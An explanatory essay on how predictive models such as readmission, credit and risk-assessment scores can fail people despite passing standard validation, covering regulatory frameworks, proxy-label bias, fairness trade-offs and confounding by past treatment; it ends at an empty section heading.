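# Identifying Failure Modes of Predictive Models Before Deployment, Beyond Standard Risk Frameworks

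## What does a standard model review check, and what does it leave out?

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates how likely or how large an outcome will be in an individual case. Banks use these models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to find patients who are likely to fall ill again, and public agencies use them to flag benefit claims that may contain mistakes. Someone then acts on the estimate. For example, a loan officer turns down an applicant, a nurse calls a patient, or an agency holds back a payment.

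Before putting a model into use, a careful organisation asks people who did not build it to review it. The reviewers mostly check whether the model predicts well and whether staff will use it for its intended purpose. These checks catch many bad models, but a model can pass both and still leave people worse off. A failure mode is a specific way in which a model, or its use in a decision, leads to a bad outcome, even if the model itself is not in error. Following a single model from its data to its effects shows how a review can miss one.

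### One model, from data to outcome

Suppose a hospital is about to send 1,000 patients home. Without further help, 100 of them will return as emergency admissions within 30 days. A support programme (calls from a nurse, a check of medicines, perhaps a home visit) might prevent some of those returns, but the hospital cannot afford to offer it to everyone.

So the hospital builds a model from data on earlier patients: their age, diagnoses, past admissions, and whether they came back. The model learns a pattern from these records and uses it to estimate each new patient's probability of emergency readmission, which is the patient's score. The hospital offers the programme to every patient who scores above a threshold, here 20%. This offer is the action, and the outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards.

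The 20% threshold reflects a value judgement. Of every five patients right at the threshold, one would return to hospital without the offer and four would not, so the hospital has in effect decided that reaching that one patient is worth making four unnecessary offers.

To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the model gives only four different scores. Without the programme, the 1,000 patients would turn out like this:

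| Score | Patients | Return as emergencies | Offer of support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 600 | 15 | No |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | No |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | Yes |

The hospital makes 150 offers, 60 to people who would have returned and 90 to people who would not. Another 40 people will return without having received an offer.

A standard review checks whether the model is accurate, meaning that it predicts the recorded outcome well on data its developers did not use for training. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions is a poor measure of this, because a model that predicted "no return" for everybody would be correct for 900 of 1,000 patients and still be useless. Reviewers therefore tend to rely on two other measures.

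One is the AUC (area under the curve), which measures ranking accuracy. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient who will return and one who will not, in which the model gives the higher score to the one who will return, counting ties as half. The model in the table orders about 82% of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.82. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

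The other is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Exactly 30 of the 100 patients who score 30% return, and the other rows match too, though real models match only approximately.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a coding mistake halves every score. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.82, and a reviewer who looked only at the AUC would see nothing wrong. But the 100 patients who used to score 30% now score 15%, which is under the threshold, so the hospital makes only 50 offers. It reaches 30 of the people who will return, down from 60.

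Validation is the whole check, in which people independent of the developers establish that the model works as intended and that its limits are known. For the model in the table, these reviewers would report good ranking and perfect calibration, and they would probably approve it if the wards apply the threshold as written. None of their figures depends on whether the programme helps anyone, so every number in the table would stay the same if the hospital replaced the programme with one that had no effect.

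### What US bank supervisors ask for

The main standard framework for this kind of review comes from US banking. Bank supervisors there have written about models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring. Their longest-standing text was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and bankers call SR 11-7.

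SR 11-7 defined model risk as the possibility that a decision does harm because it relied on a model's output that was wrong or that someone misused, and it gave two main causes. The first is that a model may have fundamental errors that make its outputs inaccurate for its design objective and intended uses. The halved scores would be an example. The second is that people may use a model wrongly or misunderstand its limits, as a ward manager would by using readmission scores to decide who could go home early when nobody had tested the model for that purpose.

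The agencies wrote that model risk arises "primarily" for these two reasons, which leaves room for others. Still, a model that meets its design objective and that staff use as designed fits neither description. If the objective was a poor choice, or the intended use does harm, a reviewer who works from the two causes has no obvious place to record the problem.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". The agencies do not specify whose finances they mean, and they leave their list of examples open, but the examples they give are all problems for a bank, such as lost money, mistakes in the accounts and poor decisions about finance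 or risk. An applicant who loses a house because of a wrong refusal also suffers a financial consequence in the ordinary sense, but the agencies do not ask the bank to look for it.

The older definition was a little wider because it counted damage to the bank's reputation as a possible result of model risk. A bank might therefore have had to consider customers it had treated badly, because their treatment could affect its reputation. Since June 2025, reputational risk has no longer been part of the Federal Reserve's bank examinations, according to a notice on its website's copy of SR 11-7. The 2026 text does not mention reputation.

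Validation under SR 26-2 has three components. To judge conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the developers' choice of data, assumptions, judgement calls and tests. For the readmission model, they might ask how the developers treated patients who died within the 30 days. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, and the table above is a small part of that comparison. Ongoing monitoring repeats the comparison once the model is live and takes account of changes in products, clients, data relevance or market conditions.

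The agencies apply "effective challenge" to all three, which means critical analysis by objective experts. These reviewers need the right expertise, enough independence, and the standing to get something changed. A reviewer who spots a problem but has no influence over the launch does not provide effective challenge.

How much of this work a model receives depends on its materiality, which the agencies base on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by portfolio size, for instance. On purpose, models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk rank higher. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than record the model and monitor whether it becomes more important. A model used in a small loan scheme for people with no other source of credit could well be deemed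 immaterial, however much a refusal would harm them.

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies also loosened some procedures. Under SR 11-7, banks were to review every model at least once a year; under the new text, the frequency depends on circumstances. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need may justify using a model before it is validated, with limits on its use or closer monitoring until then. For models that perform badly, the agencies list adjustment, recalibration, redevelopment and "overlays", which are corrections that staff apply to a model's output. They don't specify when a bank should keep a model out of use.

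The guidance also contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, although examiners can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states, slightly more cautiously, that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks, as Sanneh reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Supervisors are moving towards a focus on banks' financial risks, which include harm to the people a model scores only if that harm also costs the bank money.

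SR 26-2, the April guidance, covers credit scores and other predictive models, including those that use machine learning. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners who look at banks' AI, which officials now call "Super Intelligence." The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems and leaves predictive models under SR 26-2. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The agencies also promised in April to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI, but this was still only a plan in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) by the consultancy CRA.

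### Where exactly the gap lies

SR 26-2 covers more than prediction error. The agencies say that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. They ask banks to look at risk across models as well as within each one, because several models may depend on the same data, assumptions or methods and so go wrong together. They also expect monitoring to pick up changing conditions. Nothing in the text prevents a reviewer from questioning the choice of target under conceptual soundness.

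The agencies do not ask for a list of the ways the model could harm the people it scores. They suggest that people affected by a model's outcomes may raise useful questions about it, but they mean business managers, not borrowers. A bank can therefore follow the guidance fully without anyone asking what happens to people the model scores wrongly, or to people it scores correctly but the bank then treats badly.

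The 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models came closer to addressing that question, with an appendix on "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded it along with the 2011 guidance. A lender's compliance duties include following the law against discrimination, and that law now has to cover most of what the model guidance leaves out.

### What anti-discrimination law covers

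The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. Regulation B implements the Act.

There are two ways to show discrimination under laws of this type. Disparate treatment means that a lender treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", means that a neutral rule harms one group more without a legitimate reason. Suppose a credit model does not use sex as an input but gives great weight to unbroken employment, and so rejects more women. Even if nobody intended that result, a rejected applicant could challenge the model under the effects test, and the dispute would be about whether the lender had a good reason for the rule. The test matters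 a great deal for predictive models because most of the harm they do is unintended.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued a rule removing the effects test from it. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect in July. An unintended effect on a group is no longer enough to violate the regulation, but lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic if they design or apply it with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group.

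The official commentary on credit scoring also changed. It used to warn that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under the effects test. The new version states that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. Lenders that want to use age as a factor must still revalidate their systems regularly, but they do so by checking that the systems continue to predict risk accurately.

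The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the statutes on employment, age discrimination and housing, where it found language about the effects of an action. The CFPB finds no such language in the credit statute, and the Court has never decided whether that statute allows these claims. The bureau also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to consider protected characteristics to avoid liability and discourages them from trying new methods. Opponents cite the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. Many added that the test matters more as lending comes to depend on complex AI. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them against the change.

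The courts may yet restore the test. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the consumer group that helps represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule. No court appears to have ruled on either suit.

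Lenders can still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, which is why Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them against abandoning disparate-impact analysis. New Jersey has had broad disparate-impact rules since late 2025, and *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) describes the mortgage industry's attempt to stop them. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections in lending, housing, health care and other fields still stand and that they will enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A mortgage model's effects can therefore still create liability under federal law, while liability for a credit-card model's effects depends heavily on the state.

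Even at its broadest, though, this body of law deals only with differences between protected groups. It doesn't cover a model that equally harms everyone it scores, and it generally doesn't cover one that fails a group it doesn't protect, such as people with thin credit files.

### Two frameworks that count harm to people

Two other frameworks start from the people affected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, which is voluntary and covers AI in any sector. Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score individuals' credit or decide eligibility for public benefits, to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use.

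| | NIST framework (version 1.0) | EU AI Act, Article 9 (as adopted) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Individuals, groups and society; organisations; the environment | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system can affect |
| What must the organisation identify? | The context of use, and the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use, and risks from foreseeable misuse |
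| What if risk remains? | Document it and decide whether to proceed; stop safely if the risk is unacceptable | Reduce it by design where feasible, then by controls and by information for users; what is left must be acceptable |

They differ most from the bank guidance in the last row. NIST makes the decision to proceed a separate step, in which the organisation asks whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. If severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risk is present, NIST advises stopping until the organisation can manage the risk. But each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and nobody enforces the result.

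Article 9 has no separate stopping rule, but it has a similar effect because a provider that cannot judge the remaining risk acceptable cannot meet the article's requirements. The provider initially makes that judgement. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design and development or by supplying technical information. If a hospital buys a sound readmission model and uses its predictions to trigger a harmful action, the provider may be unable to fix much of the problem.

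Under the Act as adopted, Article 9 applies to systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so a provider should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

Both frameworks call for identifying risks to people, which SR 26-2 does not, but neither explains in much detail how a team should find them. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a standard for judging a list of risks after it has been written, and a team that has only ever looked at AUC and calibration may foresee few risks to include.

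### Three kinds of failure that a standard review tends to miss

A model may accurately predict the wrong outcome. The hospital cares about patients whose health gets worse, but its records show only who came back to its own emergency department. Someone who deteriorates at home or goes to another hospital is recorded as a success. The model learns to give such people low scores, and the scores look correct in outcomes analysis because reviewers check them against the same records. The problem is that the hospital used readmission as a proxy (a recorded quantity that stands in for what it cares about), and testing the model against that proxy cannot reveal the problem.

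A model may also predict the right thing but lead to an action that makes matters worse. For example, the support programme might replace an ordinary follow-up appointment that would have helped the patient more. To find this out, the hospital would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme. A standard review only compares the model's scores with outcomes, so a model can pass even if the programme does harm.

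Finally, the correlations behind the model may break down. Past admissions might predict very well which patients will return, until a new clinic opens nearby and the patients with the most past admissions start going there. SR 26-2 addresses changing conditions mainly through monitoring, which finds the break after it has begun to affect people. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC warned that validation is particularly important in calm periods, when estimates of loss can grow too optimistic and the available data may not reflect harder times. The 2026 guidance omits this warning, which matters most to lenders because borrowers who used to default more or less independently can start to default together.

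## How can an accurate model treat people unfairly?

Almost every predictive model predicts a proxy instead of its target, the thing the decision-maker cares about, because databases rarely record need, illness or honesty. A proxy that is slightly wrong for everybody may do little harm, but if it is more wrong for one group than for another, the model can treat one unfairly even when it predicts the proxy equally well for both.

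Unfairness can also come from the data itself. If police watch one district more closely than another, arrests there reflect the behaviour of police as well as residents. Even when the data is accurate and a score means the same thing in every group, the model may wrongly flag far more people in one group than in another. These problems require different data to detect and different remedies to fix, so a team has to look for each separately.

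### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial models to choose who gets in. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used. Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model closely, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

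The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The model used a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medicines, costs, age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

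The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The model predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scorers. But the score was a poor measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

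Both findings can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to Black patients' experiences with doctors. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

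To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but nobody has built a model that produces the 46.5% figure.

They then trained three new models that differed only in the label, the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. They tested each on a third of the data, which they had held back from training, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

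| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A reviewer could defend any of these models on its predictive performance, and a reviewer who judged them by how well they predict cost would choose the first. But changing the label a model is trained to predict nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group that gets help.

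The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index of health and cost but kept the inputs and the training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

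That is a large improvement from a simple redesign, though I would not read the 84% as the share of all unfairness removed. The new label included health, and the researchers measured success by chronic conditions, so some of the improvement came from that overlap. A condition also counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) warns that underdiagnosis in minority groups probably makes disparities look smaller than they are.

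### What has followed since 2019

UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum sold the product as Impact Pro. Within days of publication, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was correct, and a validation team that checked only how well the model predicted cost would have agreed.

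Another vendor, Milliman, tested its risk models for racial bias with similar metrics in 2020. Its models do not use past cost as an input, and later research suggests that leaving it out can help. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 inputs that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. A hospital that has to use a poor label can therefore still reduce the harm by choosing inputs carefully.

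Checking for a distorted label now takes less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method and tests it on the same case with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

Regulation has been less precise. A 2024 federal rule bars health providers from discriminating through patient care decision support tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar traits, according to the text as of February 2026 in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. Impact Pro's model used age and sex, so a provider would have had to identify it, but a search of the inputs would not have pointed to race or to the label. In a July 2024 letter, New York's financial regulator told insurers to look at results as well as inputs, by assessing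 underwriting and pricing tools for disproportionate effects, and to seek less biased alternatives, as Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reported.

Before deployment, a team can expose a bad proxy by asking whether people in different groups who have the same score are equally well off on the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, whose pilot covered 30-day readmission models like the one in the running example, contains a more general version of this question. To answer the question, the team needs to know each person's group and have a second, closer measure of the target, at least for a sample. The hospital could call a few hundred former patients, including low scorers who never came back, and ask how they are. AUC and calibration cannot replace those calls because reviewers calculate both from the proxy.

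### When unequal treatment produces the record

The hospital in the Obermeyer study had better measures of health in its own files. In other settings, every available record comes from the same unequal process. Courts, for example, want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their data show only whether the police arrested that person again.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people with past convictions, and 100 people in each will reoffend. Police arrest 60 of the reoffenders in the heavily patrolled district and 20 in the other. A model trained on arrests could score everyone in the first district at 6% and everyone in the second at 2%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated to arrests, but the true reoffending rate is 10% in both districts.

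Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the term label bias for any systematic error in how a label measures its target, so the term covers health costs as well as arrests. They cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study compared speeding tickets with speeds estimated from mobile phones and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding. Many offences also never lead to an arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

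Giving a model more information can make this problem worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. Suppose also that neighbourhood has little effect on offending. The person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That person is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. If the developers add neighbourhood to the model, it will predict arrests more accurately and crime less accurately.

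Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule that developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the target, or the reverse. They prove that leaving it out reduces the average squared error on the target when there is one extra input and its effect on the prediction is linear.

Nobody observes the target, so when the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests from one US county, they had to simulate who really reoffended. Leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. The researchers could not tell from the data which was true. I think the result is most useful as a warning against treating a rise in accuracy as proof that an input belongs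 in the model.

Medical records can also carry bias into models. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* (2026), a literature review, this can happen when laboratory tests such as lactate are ordered unequally. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) says that a recorded diagnosis may reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources.

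A team can look for this by asking who had to act before an outcome entered the record, and whether they acted in the same way for everyone. Testing the answer requires data from outside that process, because ordinary test data come from the same police, doctors or investigators as the training data. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe a diabetes model whose label combines past diagnoses with a blood test from a national health survey. With diagnoses alone, the model could underestimate risk in groups that see doctors less often. A benefits agency could investigate a random sample of claims, including ones that nobody suspected. If no such data exist, the team can at least simulate the target under several plausible assumptions and check whether it would still choose the same model.

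### Equal calibration, unequal errors

Now suppose the recorded outcome is exactly the target and everyone has recorded it fairly. A model scores two groups of 1,000 people each, giving every person either 60% or 20%, and the scores are accurate in both groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B score 60%, and the organisation flags all of these people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 60% | 500 people, 300 with the outcome | 200 people, 120 with the outcome |
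| Score 20% | 500 people, 100 with the outcome | 800 people, 160 with the outcome |
| Base rate (share with the outcome) | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those without the outcome) | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |
| False negative rate (missed, among those with the outcome) | 100 of 400, or 25% | 160 of 280, or 57% |

People who will not have the outcome are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If a flag counts as a prediction of "yes", the model is correct for 70% of group A and 76% of group B, and its AUCs are 0.71 and 0.66. These figures don't reveal the disparity because they don't separate wrong flags from missed cases. Checking calibration by group doesn't reveal it either, because the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

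This pattern does not come from careless modelling. Chouldechova shows why with a formula that links four quantities: the base rate *p*, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The correct flags in a group come to *p* × (1 − FNR) of its members. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives:

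FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate for group A is 40/60 × 40/60 × 75%, or 33%. For group B it is 28/72 × 40/60 × 43%, or 11%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the flags are never wrong or never identify a true case.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They consider three conditions:

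- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, *p*. If people without the outcome have an average score of *x* and people with it have an average score of *y*, then *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, or (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*). With *x* and *y* fixed, raising *p* shrinks the left side and increases the right. Two groups with different base rates can therefore share the same *x* and *y* only if both sides are zero, which means everyone without the outcome scores 0% and everyone with it scores 100%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates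 or nearly perfect prediction.

### Which measure should matter?

These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the defendants, all from one Florida county, and found that both sides had described the tool correctly. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a tool whose high scores were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

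Which measure to use depends partly on what a flag does to someone. Suppose each flag in the worked example adds 90 days in custody. Among people who would never have had the outcome, those in group A then spend about 20 days more in custody on average than those in group B, because the model flags them at a rate 22 percentage points higher. But if a flag brings help, as in the readmission example, group B has the stronger complaint, because the model misses 57% of its members who need help and only 25% of group A's.

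Coots and colleagues argue against equalising error rates between groups. Their main example is a lung cancer model. The recommended threshold for screening is a 2% risk, where a scan's expected benefits equal its expected harms. At that threshold the model misses 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people. To bring the share missed to about 15% in every group, clinicians would need thresholds ranging from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people. A Black patient with a 2.2% risk would then lose a worthwhile scan, and a Hispanic patient with a 1.2% risk would get one that is likely to do more harm than good.

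I find this persuasive for screening, where the same person bears the harms and gets the benefits. It is weaker for detention. A wrongly detained defendant is harmed for the sake of other people's safety, so nobody can defend the threshold as the best one for that defendant, and it matters more which group carries the burden. However, Chouldechova calculates that matching the groups' false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable would mean missing about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of flags differ, for example by using separate cut-offs, although cut-offs based on race would raise a problem of disparate treatment.

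Anti-discrimination law doesn't determine which of these statistics to use either. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) criticise researchers for treating unequal outcomes alone as evidence of discrimination under UK law. They argue that one must also examine whether the prediction target and the inputs are legitimate. Examining the target includes checking for label bias, which Coots and colleagues also treat as a real problem even though they reject equal error rates. A team should therefore check the label first, because error rates calculated from a wrong label are also wrong.

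Once the label looks sound, the team should ask who is harmed by a wrong flag and by a missed case, and how often each error happens in each group. For that it needs scores, outcomes and group membership for a representative test sample, as well as the threshold the organisation will use. A large gap between groups deserves investigation, even though some gap may be unavoidable. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a suicide model that detected 62% of suicides among White patients and 10% among Black patients. These two figures aren't enough to tell whether the gap came from a difference in base rates or from a model that worked worse for Black patients. Better data might fix the second problem.

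### Is the model fairer than the people it replaces?

Defenders of predictive models often reply, with good reason, that human judgement may be worse. Chouldechova notes that a large literature finds statistical risk tools more accurate than professionals. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing a model with a panel of judges would not remove the conflict.

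A model that predicts more accurately than a human decision-maker is not necessarily fairer, and their accuracy is hard to compare. If accuracy is measured by arrests, a model trained on arrests may score higher than a judge who is better at predicting crime. Outcomes are also missing for many of the people who matter most. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

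In the Obermeyer study, doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, so the doctors corrected little or none of the cost model's bias. If the programme had used a model that predicted health instead of cost, and had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black. But the doctors were working with the biased scores, and the study cannot show how they would have chosen without them.

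Recent evidence on whether models are fairer than human decision-makers is mostly indirect. The 2026 reviews of burn care and cardiovascular medicine trace some bias in models to unequal testing and diagnosis by clinicians, so those clinicians are hard to treat as a neutral baseline. The model isn't necessarily fairer, since it may repeat their habits across every hospital that buys it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that test people and a model on the same cases and judge both against the target are hard to find. An organisation that wants to defend its model on these grounds will probably have to run the comparison itself, as Amsterdam tried to do with a welfare model before deciding whether to keep it.

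## How can acting on an accurate prediction make outcomes worse?

To decide whom to help, the hospital needs to know whether the support programme would prevent a patient's readmission, but a readmission score only estimates how likely the patient is to return.

Statisticians define the effect of acting using two possible outcomes for each person, Y₁ if the organisation acts and Y₀ if it does not. For people with characteristics *x*, the effect is P(Y₁ = 1 | *x*) − P(Y₀ = 1 | *x*). A standard predictive model instead estimates P(Y = 1 | *x*), the probability of the outcome under whatever mix of action and inaction those people received in the past.

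Ranking people by risk can therefore differ from ranking them by how much they would gain. Suppose the programme lowers the readmission risk of patients who score 30% to 20%, because many of them come back after they mix up their medicines, but lowers the risk of patients who score 60% only to 56%, because most of them have advanced illnesses that a nurse's calls cannot slow. If the hospital can afford 50 offers and gives them to the patients with the higher score, it prevents 2 readmissions. The same 50 offers would prevent 5 if they went to patients who score 30%, though the model's AUC is 0.82 in both cases.

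Here the hospital only wastes some money. It does more harm when past care produced the low scores and the hospital withdraws that care because of them.

### The pneumonia model that scored asthma as a protection

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The goal was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. On one set of patients, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

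The warning came from a third method, which produced readable rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatics home, it would have removed the care that made their risk low.

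A standard test could not have exposed the problem, because new patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. More data of the same kind would not have helped much either. Presumably few asthmatics in the records went without intensive treatment, so the belief that asthmatics would have done badly at home is based on medical knowledge.

The developers knew several ways to fix how the networks handled asthma, such as removing it as an input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried more about similar patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression because a person can read its weights and correct them.

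Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. The model had the same asthma pattern and two similar ones that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

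Readable models help, but readers will only question a pattern that looks wrong. If intensive care had lowered the asthmatics' risk from very high to average, the model would have given asthma a weight near zero, and probably nobody would have asked about it. Deleting an input also only partly fixes the problem if the developers then retrain the model, because related inputs, such as wheezing in this dataset, can pick up part of the same pattern.

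### How past treatment gets into a score

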